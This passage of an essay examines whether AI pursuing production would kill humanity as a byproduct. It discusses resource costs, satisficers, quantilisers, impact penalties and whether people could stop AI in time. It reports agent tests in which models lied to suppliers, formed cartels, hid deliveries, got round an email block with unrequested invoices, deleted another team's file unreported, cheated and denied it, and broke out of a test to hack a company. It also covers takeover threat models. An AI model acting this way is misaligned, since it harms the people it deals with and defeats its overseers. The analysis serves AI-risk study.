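A system that outgrew the Earth could surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. People sometimes argue that with so much energy available in space, a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky answers this in the same MIRI essay in which he discusses comparative advantage. If R is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, the fraction of sunlight that reaches the Earth is

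R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or just under half a billionth. Leaving a gap for the Earth would cost the system that fraction of its income. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he is rich. Yudkowsky compares offering to trade for the sunlight to trying to sell Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77, when he could buy one more cheaply elsewhere.

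The figure counts only the light that would reach the Earth. Because the Sun appears as a wide disc, a sphere of collectors at Mercury's distance would need a gap some 860,000 kilometres across for people on Earth to see the whole Sun. Unless collectors farther out caught the light that passed through the gap and missed the Earth, the share of its income that the system gave up would rise to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, equivalent to $2.3 million for Arnault.

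The essay *On Eating the Sun* argues that a very advanced AI would have reason to take the Sun apart to build computers, because the Sun contains nearly all the matter within four light years. Somebody would then have to light the Earth artificially, because a gap in the solar collectors would no longer be enough. This would use only a tiny fraction of the Sun's mass. A year of sunlight for the Earth carries as much energy as about 60,000 tonnes of matter, and the Sun has a mass of 2 × 10²⁷ tonnes. But the system would have to look after people deliberately instead of just leaving them alone.

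Readers of the MIRI essay objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. One added that people would only be asking to keep something they already had, which a real billionaire might well grant. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this, writing that Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie or anything else he wanted, and that the argument depends almost entirely on what he wants. The solar system is so large that an AI system would give up very little by sparing people, but it would still need a reason to spare them.

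### How much concern would be enough

As in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a system that cares slightly about people spares them only while doing so takes less of its resources than it would give up for them. If it would give up at most one millionth of its resources, and sparing people takes half a billionth, it spares them, since it would give up about 2,000 times what is needed.

Christiano replies to this kind of argument that w could easily be large enough. He estimates that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. A trillionth of the world's present income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting animals, preserving landscapes and honouring gods that most people do not believe in. Minds with complicated preferences might therefore care slightly about the civilisation that made them. There is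 some further reason to expect this of systems that learn from human writing and that people train to seem kind.

Soares answers that there are many ways to care slightly about people, and that few of them would leave people living as they wish. A system might keep altered versions of people, or grant wishes that ruin them. Christiano thinks the kind of caring that would leave people living as they wish is less rare than this suggests. A person who wanted to help a weaker species could ask its members what they wanted, and would quickly learn that they did not want to die.

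In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research agrees with Yudkowsky that if AI systems had all the power and no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a byproduct of industrial expansion. But Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources AI could eventually reach. Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to do this, either because they cared about people or because other powerful beings might reward them. Allowing for cases where a slight motive would not be enough, Greenblatt estimates that if AI had already taken over, the chance that industrial expansion would kill everyone is about 15 per cent.

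Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. One reader accepted the reasoning but put the chance of even slight concern for people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, so the disagreement is almost entirely about w. No experiment has measured w, because current models have never had the power to gain anything by letting humanity die.

A system with only a small motive to spare people might also do less for them than they would want. Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter, because that would take fewer resources than preserving the planet. People would survive but lose their homes, their independence and any say in what happened next.

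A reader of the MIRI essay also argued that a system that tried to kill people for their atoms would have to defeat both them and the law, and that other AI systems would trust it less afterwards, while the atoms it gained are plentiful elsewhere. This objection is much weaker against the loss of farmland or a stable climate, because the system would gain more and the harm may build up for years before anyone recognises it as an attack.

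### The cost while industry is still on Earth

The fractions of a billionth are the Earth's share of what an AI could eventually control in space. But the machine economy would have to grow on the Earth first, where people need a large share of the available resources. Leaving the arable land to farmers would mean about 11 per cent less energy than covering all the ice-free land with solar panels. A system with a w of one millionth would spare people half a billionth of the Sun's light, but it wouldn't give up 11 per cent of its power supply for them.

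A very patient system would still do so, because it would regard a delay on the Earth as trivial compared with billions of years of expansion. This is why Greenblatt measures the loss as a month's delay. The delay matters more if the goal is to produce as much as possible by a fixed date. If output doubles every year, a month's delay at the start reduces the final rate of output by about 6 per cent. If output doubles every week, as in the fastest industrial explosion, a 30-day delay reduces it by 95 per cent.

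Greenblatt lists impatience of this kind among the reasons why slight concern might not be enough. Another is a race between AI systems that cannot coordinate, which Christiano thinks is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Expanding a few days sooner adds almost nothing to the total that AI systems can collect, but it can give one system a much larger share at the others' expense. Each system might therefore refuse to slow down alone, even if it would prefer a world with people in it. Finally, a system might care slightly about people but never act on that concern, just as large organisations seldom pursue very minor aims unrelated to their main work, even when those aims would cost very little.

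Christiano nevertheless doubts that the cost of sparing people would be high in an economy of competing firms. In the discussion of the production web, he considered whether a habitable environment could become very expensive relative to output, and found no version of this plausible. Today's figures partly support him. Farming accounts for about 4 per cent of world output. If output grew 60-fold and food cost the same as now, feeding everyone would take less than 0.1 per cent of output.

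But food might not cost the same, because rents could rise as fast as the economy. Christiano's doubt is therefore most convincing if industry moves into space early or people learn to grow food on much less land, and least convincing for the period when machines have already filled the deserts but building on Earth is still cheaper than building in space.

### Indifferent systems and human owners

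The amount of production lost by sparing people matters mainly in an economy where people still own something, because they can pay to make up for the loss if they can afford it. An indifferent system that can take what it wants will not give up any production to spare them, however small the loss.

Suppose that an Earth-bound economy produces 1,000 units a year, and that keeping enough land, water and energy for people costs 110. If people own a fifth of the economy, they receive 200 and can afford this, but if they own only a twentieth, they receive 50 and cannot. Now suppose that industry expands into space, so that output reaches a million units while the cost stays at 110. A share of one thousandth then brings in 1,000 units, which is more than enough. The firms leave the farms alone because the owners outbid them or refuse to sell, even though no machine in this example cares about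 people.

People with almost any property that others respected could easily buy half a billionth of the sunlight, but the smallness of that share would not protect anyone from Yudkowsky's superintelligence. Owners are more at risk in the earlier period, when 11 per cent might be more than they have, and they might lose their property before the price falls.

Property rights also protect land and water better than they protect the climate, because a farmer can refuse to sell a field or a well, but nobody owns the temperature. Waste heat is therefore an externality. A firm that added a terawatt of it would warm the planet by less than 0.002 °C, but 1,200 such firms would warm it by nearly 2 °C, even if each had paid in full for its land, water and fuel. Unless somebody limited the total, people could lose the harvest even if they owned every field on Earth.

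## Whether anyone would build a system that pursues production single-mindedly

The version of the byproduct argument with one powerful system depends on premise 5, that people will build a system that puts output above people's need for farmland and a stable climate. A common reply is that nobody would build one, because a machine that might ruin its owner is hard to sell.

### Between a thermostat and a maximiser

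Grace imagines a range of machines that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A thermostat only switches the heating on and off, and a cleverer machine also controls the windows. Much further along the range, a system might rebuild the house, pay for research into heating and run a mining empire, all to control the temperature of one room more reliably.

No real machine is a perfect maximiser, because no computer has enough power to compare every possible action. Grace therefore uses the term "pseudo-agents" for all real goal-directed systems, including people. Weak pseudo-agents behave less like maximisers than people do but are still useful. One example is a household robot that follows a huge number of fixed rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The rules could keep a house tidy, but the robot doesn't look for new ways to make it tidier, so it would never lock the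 family out to keep the floor clean.

Some researchers expect such systems to become more like maximisers, because inconsistent preferences lead to losses. Suppose a system prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it pays a penny each time it swaps for a fruit it prefers, after three swaps it will have the fruit it started with and three pence less. It therefore has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Grace accepts that this creates some pressure, but points out that nobody knows how strong it is. A system that corrects one preference at a time might also move the inconsistency elsewhere. The household robot has no rule that would lead it to examine its preferences.

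Buyers have their own reasons to avoid maximisers. If maximisers do great damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they will also do smaller damage that their owners notice. Grace compares the buyer's choice to hiring, where employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who pursues the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Suppose that a shop owner can set how hard an agent pursues sales on a dial, m, from 0 to 10. Each notch brings in £12 a day, but side effects such as angry customers cost the owner m² pounds. The owner's gain is

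12m − m²

which is highest at m = 6, so the owner leaves the dial well short of the maximum. If the agent also does m² pounds of harm to people outside the shop, the best setting for everyone together is 3. Grace likewise expects buyers to choose more goal-directed systems than would be best for society, though not extreme ones.

This argument works only for harm that the owner suffers and can see in time. The owner would turn the dial to 10 if all the harm fell on other people, or if the agent worked well for years and did its damage only once it had enough power, as in the revenue maximiser example.

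### Services instead of agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for nanotechnology, described how people could do without powerful agents in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected companies to develop many AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and computing power. Someone who wanted a bottle factory could ask one service for ten designs and another to estimate their costs, then choose a design. A service that designs factories for an hour and then stops doesn't need land of its own. The services could be far better than people at their tasks. Some would help to develop new services, so progress would not depend on a single self-improving machine.

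Drexler accepted that people could build a unified agent with the same technology, but thought they could get what they wanted without one. Grace adds that an agent should be compared with a person who has equally good tools. Someone who can multiply quickly in their head may save a little on groceries, but has hardly any advantage when buying a house, because anyone would use a calculator for that. For large, important tasks, then, agents might not be much better than people with tools, and people might prefer tools because they cannot verify what an agent is pursuing.

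This approach is slow because a person has to connect the services. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and each takes a machine one minute to do and a person ten minutes to review. The job takes more than 18 hours with the reviews and less than two without them. Sooner or later somebody will write a program that passes each result straight to the next step, which turns the combined services into an agent. The writer Gwern Branwen predicted this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that agents would be cheaper to use and better at learning, because they can choose what to try next.

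Branwen was right about the demand for agents, and the forecast that tools would be enough has failed. In 2022 Grace described the possibility that people would mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, such as image generators, and that agents would remain a small part of the economy. By 2026 companies were increasingly relying on agents that work on their own, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than competitors"). Drexler's picture is still partly right, since most agents work on a bounded task and stop when they finish it.

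### Why somebody might build one anyway

Markets reward companies for profit, so the obvious instruction for a company to give its AI is to maximise profit. Dominic Leggett goes further in *Feeding the Beast* (2021), arguing that a superintelligent machine that threatens humanity may already exist in the form of corporate capitalism. Whether an economic system counts as a machine is debatable, but Leggett's argument weakens the objection that nobody would build something devoted to a single number, because people have long maintained institutions that come fairly close.

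People have also given AI agents a production goal. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine, the instructions tell the agent to maximise its profits and that only its final bank balance counts. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents used real money and were instructed to "Make as much money as you can, starting now." These are tests, but an ordinary business owner could easily give an agent the same instruction.

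Some people will give AI systems much worse goals than maximising production. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up an early agent program, named it ChaosGPT, and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter. One person with bad judgement can therefore give a system a terrible goal, though ChaosGPT was far too weak to do any harm.

A system asked to maximise something will not necessarily pursue it single-mindedly, because the request is only one influence on what it does. Developers train most current agents to follow instructions and to behave like a particular character. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on a written constitution that describes how they should behave. Arbel and colleagues note that an agent's objectives emerge from its training data, rewards, instructions and accumulated memories, and that no human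 fully controls or observes this mixture.

The mixture makes it less likely that a one-line instruction will completely control the agent's behaviour, but it also makes it harder to know what the agent is pursuing. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. A developer could therefore produce a system with a harmful goal unintentionally, although a general tendency to cheat is very different from a goal of making as many bottles as possible.

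Competition might also make agents' goals more consistent. Arbel and colleagues argue that if AI systems ran companies of the kind they propose, companies whose managers pursued conflicting goals would waste their resources and fail, and the survivors would pursue coherent goals. But coherent goals can include obeying the law and looking after customers, so this argument is a much better reason to expect companies to become more goal-directed than to expect them to become single-minded.

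### A year with a vending machine

Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 to run a simulated vending machine business for one year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the machine's spot. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

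Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average balances from six runs per model and describes how the models behaved. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
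| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

Some of the lies took planning. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate deliveries as a standing policy.

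Earlier models had sought power over their rivals. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations, the same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Not all such agreements lasted. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

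This is good evidence that agents with a profit goal sometimes lie and collude to reach it, but weak evidence that they maximise profit. The designers estimate that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times the best average. Opus 5.5 also considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, although it was told that only the balance counted, so something other than profit was affecting its choices.

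Claude Fable 5.2 was even more cautious. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* ("AI runs a vending machine for a year, Claude guesses it is an exam and ranks 12th", 2026), the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper that describes it. It suspected that failing suppliers were traps and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. A competent maximiser would have used its knowledge of the test to raise its score.

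The same awareness makes many test results harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Anthropic said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. An agent that behaves well in a simulation might therefore behave differently in a real shop, and one that lies to a simulated supplier might be more honest with a real one.

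### Real shops and real money

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. A customer offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, and Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it paid. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) attributes the losses in this first phase to mistakes and to discounts that customers exploited. The shop did better in a second phase, but the experimenters had introduced a newer model, new instructions, better tools and additional AI staff together, so nobody can tell which change helped.

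Journalists at the Wall Street Journal later talked a similar machine into giving away its entire stock. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts this episode and describes an AI-run shop that was still losing money in September 2026. In these cases the agent failed by complying too readily with whoever was talking to it, which is close to the opposite of pursuing profit at everyone else's expense.

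In its experiment, Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours. The models sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked software for faults and advertised it by email until its provider blocked it. It then sent 50 strangers invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not requested. In its reasoning, it described the invoices as a legitimate way around the email limit. Grok 4.5 took hundreds of addresses from a forum for job seekers and emailed some of them. One recipient complained of getting about three emails a day. The experimenters stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

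Qwen's invoices are a small example of premise 2, because the agent treated a restriction as an obstacle to its goal and found a way around it. But almost all of the seven agents chose to spend most of the 72 hours asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. A maximiser would not do that while it had money and time left, unless it predicted that every available action would lose money.

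A larger test in late 2026 raised exactly that possibility. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

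Astra came first by deciding that doing nothing would be most profitable. It asked for human help 21 times, declined to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and turned away paying customers because it read a delivery rule too literally. Gemini twice entered invented birth dates on forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date.

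An agent that had really done nothing would have beaten every business in the test, so Astra's strategy was consistent with maximising profit, but it would have made no sense for a system whose goal was output. However, 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) ("AI opens 15 real companies, 77 hours, 12 orders, none profitable") reports Andon Labs' view that Astra's decision was based more on pessimism than on data. The trial also lasted just over three days, which is too short for most new businesses to make a profit.

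### Cheating on ordinary tasks

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

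GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1 per cent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. This resembles the byproduct argument on a small scale, because the task's goal covered free space but not the other team's needs.

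The low rates may not hold on harder tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found in July that all five models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. InternetUA describes a more serious case from the same month, in which a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

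These results show agents breaking rules, and the Hugging Face case shows agents competent enough to take something valuable that belonged to someone else. The results don't show maximising, because the agents were trying to pass a test with a maximum score. The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, and that they can greatly reduce it and still build agents.

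### Training for sales

The business tests mostly gave finished models a goal in their instructions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to succeed in a simulated market. Each model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and twenty simulated customers, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the seller on the pitch that most customers preferred. In another version, the seller also learned to predict the customers' comments. They used another AI model to check the pitches for claims that did not match the product description.

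El and Zou told the models to remain truthful. Llama's new pitches beat its old ones about 56 per cent of the time, and the share containing false claims rose from 2.3 to 2.4 or 2.6 per cent, depending on the method. Human readers also preferred the new pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. Qwen sold barely more than before, but its rate of false claims rose from 0.9 to 1.3 or 1.4 per cent.

Results for social media posts were more mixed. Qwen's rate of disinformation rose from 1.7 to as much as 4.8 per cent as its posts became more popular, while Llama's fell from 7.8 to as little as 5.5 per cent. Overall, misconduct rose in nine-tenths of the comparisons. The experiment shows that training on what customers choose can make a model slightly more dishonest without anyone asking for it. But for sales, the absolute changes were well under one percentage point, and a model that wrote sales pitches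 had no opportunity to seize anything.

Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested for maximising more directly in *BioBlue* (2025), using simple simulations in which more is not always better. In some, a language model had to keep a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature. In others, it had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, or balance several needs. The models often did well at first, then began increasing one quantity without limit and ignoring the rest, and usually did not recover.

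Of these tests, BioBlue comes closest to showing runaway maximising, even though its models were instructed to do the opposite. But the models may have started repeating their own recent actions, which would produce the same pattern without any search for better ways to raise the number. Such incompetence could still be dangerous in a system that ran a reservoir or a power station, though the system would have no reason to resist correction.

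### Targets that count as enough

Several designs are meant to get useful work from an agent without having it maximise. The simplest is satisficing, a word the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s. O'Neill and colleagues recommend it for companies. A satisficing agent that runs a bottle plant with a target of 1,000 bottles a day accepts any plan that it expects to meet the target, and gains nothing by making more.

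A satisficer may still choose an extreme plan. Running the plant as usual might produce 1,000 bottles a day, and seizing the neighbouring farm might produce 5,000. Both plans meet the target, so the choice depends on which one the system happens to consider first. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2011 that building a maximiser to do the job would also meet the target. A target therefore removes the reason to prefer extreme plans without ruling them out. The design also fails if the system keeps trying to make success more certain, as in the mathematics problem.

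### Choosing among the plans people would make

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed quantilisers in 2016 to deal with extreme plans. A quantiliser starts with many plans of the kind a person might ordinarily make. It ranks them by expected output, keeps the best fraction, q, and picks one at random. If q is 1 per cent and there are 10,000 plans, it picks from the best 100. A maximiser always picks the top plan, and a plan that succeeds by doing something terrible is most likely to rank there.

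This design comes with a guarantee. If H is the expected harm from an ordinary plan chosen at random, the expected harm from the quantiliser's choice is at most

H / q

If one ordinary plan in a million would be disastrous, a quantiliser with q at 1 per cent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan. This guarantee holds even if nobody can identify the disastrous plans in advance.

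However, the risk adds up, so a system that made 10,000 independent choices at that level of risk would have up to a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. The collection of ordinary plans also has to be safe to begin with, and buying a powerful maximiser might soon be an ordinary plan. Finally, a quantiliser cannot do much better than the best things people would occasionally do. It could run a bottle factory well, but would probably not cure a disease that no human plan had a realistic chance of curing.

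### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to subtract a penalty for changing the world. The system then maximises

G − λI

where G is output, I measures the system's impact and λ sets how much impact counts. Suppose that a careful plan makes 100 crates with an impact of 2, while a ruthless one makes 120 with an impact of 30. If λ is 1, the careful plan scores 98 and the ruthless one 90, so the system is careful. If λ is 0.5, they score 99 and 105, and the system is ruthless.

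The hardest part is measuring impact without listing everything people care about. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed counting how many states of the world the system makes unreachable. Breaking a vase would count for more than moving it, because it is harder to undo. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proposed measuring how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve a range of other goals. That measure penalises gaining power as well as doing damage, so it addresses premise 2 directly.

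Both measures need a baseline to compare the world with. If the baseline is the starting state, the system has reason to stop people from changing anything, including by eating food. If the baseline is what would have happened had the system done nothing, it may undo its own good work. In one of Krakovna's examples, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, then puts the vase back because it would have broken had the robot done nothing. A penalty can also discourage large changes that people want, such as ending a famine. A clever system might also build a second machine whose effects the penalty does not count.

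### Whether competition would let firms keep milder designs

A company that adopts any of these designs gives up some output. In the example with the crates, halving λ raises production by 20 per cent. Suppose the profits from ordinary plans follow a bell curve with an average of £100 and a standard deviation of £10. A quantiliser that chooses from the best 1 per cent of plans earns about £127 on average, and one that chooses from the best 0.1 per cent earns about £134. A firm could gain just over 5 per cent by accepting a limit on expected harm ten times as high. Firms in an industry with thin profit margins might well do so, particularly if other people would suffer most of the harm.

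The vending tests offer mixed evidence. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Opus 5.5, which refused to join cartels, earned 17 per cent less than Opus 5, which always took part in them. Yet GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of them without lying. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparisons cannot isolate how much good conduct reduces earnings, but they show that a more capable model can be honest and still earn more, at least against less capable rivals.

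The Gray Swan results also support Grace's argument. The seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, so good behaviour has not kept their makers out of the market. Customers have a reason to pay for models that don't cheat, because an agent that fakes its results hasn't done the work they paid for.

That reason does not extend to everyone the agent deals with. When Opus 5.5 tricked a supplier into matching a price that nobody had offered, the supplier lost money and the vending business gained. Buyers will demand agents that are loyal to them, and competing developers may well supply them, but a business owner has much less reason to pay extra for an agent that also avoids harming suppliers, neighbours or the climate. Governments could change this by making owners liable for the harm their agents do, or by requiring every firm in an industry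 to apply the same penalty for side effects, so that no firm would lose business to a less careful rival.

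## Whether people would stop it in time

The byproduct argument fails if some firms build reckless systems but people stop them before they do too much damage. Premise 6 is that nobody will stop them in time. Many readers find this the hardest premise to accept, because it seems to require governments, companies and voters to do nothing for years while the danger grows.

### The checkpoints argument

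The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2018 that the straightforward way to deal with an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice that a computer was trying to wipe them out, and then turn it off. Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, and so would try to keep them alive. A superintelligence could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and people could change their minds at many points before automation was complete.

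*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) combines these remarks into one formal argument. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it depends on, automate the whole economy, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. People could intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they are able to prevent the threat.

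Swoboda and colleagues think only the first checkpoint offers much hope. Once a superintelligence existed, it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, break into military networks and hide copies of itself in many places. Stopping people from building one is more promising, but this requires recognising in advance that a system is dangerous and then cooperating to prohibit it. AI models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and the tools for studying a model's inner workings can produce plausible but misleading results. Cooperation also has a poor record. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading laboratory joined.

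The case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on defining a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. A system that was only very good at running factories might be unable to hide from the police. The order of the checkpoints can also differ. In the version of the byproduct argument with many competing firms, ordinary systems automate the economy, and no superintelligence has to exist.

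The checkpoints argument has a gap of its own, because being able to intervene is different from doing it. People would have to notice the danger, agree on a response, have the power to carry it out and be able to bear the cost. Suppose that at each checkpoint there is an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of these requirements, given that people have met the ones before it. They then meet all four only 41 per cent of the time. If the five checkpoints are independent, the chance that people fail at every one is

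0.59⁵ ≈ 0.07

or 7 per cent. But if whatever blocks them at the first checkpoint also blocks them at the rest, the chance is 59 per cent. The number of checkpoints therefore matters less than whether people would fail at all of them for the same reason. An industry that can prevent a law this year can probably prevent it in five years' time, when it will be richer.

### One sudden system

The main difficulty with a single powerful system is noticing the danger in time. A maximiser might behave well until nobody could stop it, like the bottle plant that bought its water only while seizing it was too risky. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022), the AI researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein agree that people will mostly avoid building systems they know to be harmful. They worry that the methods for keeping AI under control might work well up to some level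 of ability and then fail suddenly. If so, years of good results would not show that a more capable system was safe.

People would easily agree to stop an AI system after it openly attacked them, since hardly anybody would defend it. Before an attack, experts would probably disagree about the evidence of danger, as they do now. Switching a system off does little harm at first. A company that does so early loses some revenue, but once the system runs the power grid, switching it off could leave hospitals without electricity.

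People's power to stop the system would depend on how much more capable it was than they were. Grace argues that being cleverer than any single person would give a machine much less power than it seems. Most human power comes from shared knowledge and organisation, which is why an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, while a Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to fetch water. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and a machine somewhat cleverer than one physicist could not have replaced them all. A machine would also need people's cooperation to use what society has accumulated. People could refuse to let AI systems own property, receive wages or hold office, and could prefer human staff wherever trust matters.

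Jenner and Treutlein answer that developers will not stop at systems slightly cleverer than a person. People want things that are very hard to achieve, such as preventing all diseases, and they compete with one another, so they will keep asking for more capable systems until some could overpower humanity. One reader objected that people's defences would improve too, partly because they could use some AI systems to watch others. A modern soldier is far more dangerous than the 168 Spaniards who began the conquest of the Inca Empire, but no soldier can take over a country alone, and coups often fail because the plotters cannot trust one another. On this view, the outcome depends largely on whether AI systems would help their owners catch a rogue system or side with it. Copies of one model might trust one another much more easily than human plotters do.

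### A slow change that brings cheap goods

A slow change gives people more time to act, but is harder to stop in other ways. Automating an economy takes thousands of ordinary purchases, so people may never face a single decision about whether to go ahead. Jenner and Treutlein also mention that people might not notice the world gradually losing almost everything of value.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a reason institutions might respond badly even to a danger they know about. Visible emergencies attract money and attention, so governments move their analysts from prevention to crisis response. After enough crises, they no longer have the staff to recognise a slow problem or to question what AI systems recommend. In Sahoo's simulation, people lose the capacity to recover after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 if governments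 adopt the usual safeguards. These figures come from a speculative model in which each loss of capacity leads to further losses, so they are not forecasts.

News outlets have already covered the general idea, so complete surprise seems unlikely. In September 2026, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* told a general audience about machines that turn the Earth into paperclip factories. A month later, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced gradual disempowerment and suggested in its headline that it might be the hardest scenario to stop. But people who have heard of a scenario would find it much harder to recognise in economic statistics, especially if incomes are rising and prices are falling.

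Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily." They think agreeing to act would be harder than noticing the problem, because companies that profit from automation would also be lobbying governments. Customers who enjoy the cheap goods and people whose pensions depend on the companies' shares would have mixed interests.

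The more people depend on the machines, the more harm stopping them would do. For this reason, governments in one variant of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* could end the production web only through civil war. The story is fictional, but a real government would face the same difficulty, because closing the firms that supplied most of the country's food would cause the famine it wanted to prevent.

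Growing evidence of danger may not lead people to stop the machines if the loss from stopping grows just as fast. Suppose that a disaster would cause a loss of 100, and that people stop the machines only if the expected loss, which is the probability of disaster times 100, is greater than the loss from stopping. In the first year they put the probability at 1 per cent, and stopping would mean a loss of 2, so they carry on. Ten years later they put it at 20 per cent, but stopping would now mean a loss of 40, so they carry on again. Both decisions are reasonable given what they know at the time. If they had known at the start what they know later, they would have accepted a loss of 2 to avoid an expected loss of 20.

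One remedy is to limit the disruption that stopping would cause. Switzerland requires companies to hold several months' supply of staple foods, fuel and medicines in case imports fail. A country could similarly keep some farms, power stations and trained people able to work without the automated firms. Sahoo recommends deliberate inefficiency of this kind, including protected budgets for prevention and decisions that people must make for themselves. Such reserves look wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong, so a government would have to defend them against people who wanted to spend the money elsewhere.

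### The comparison with corporations

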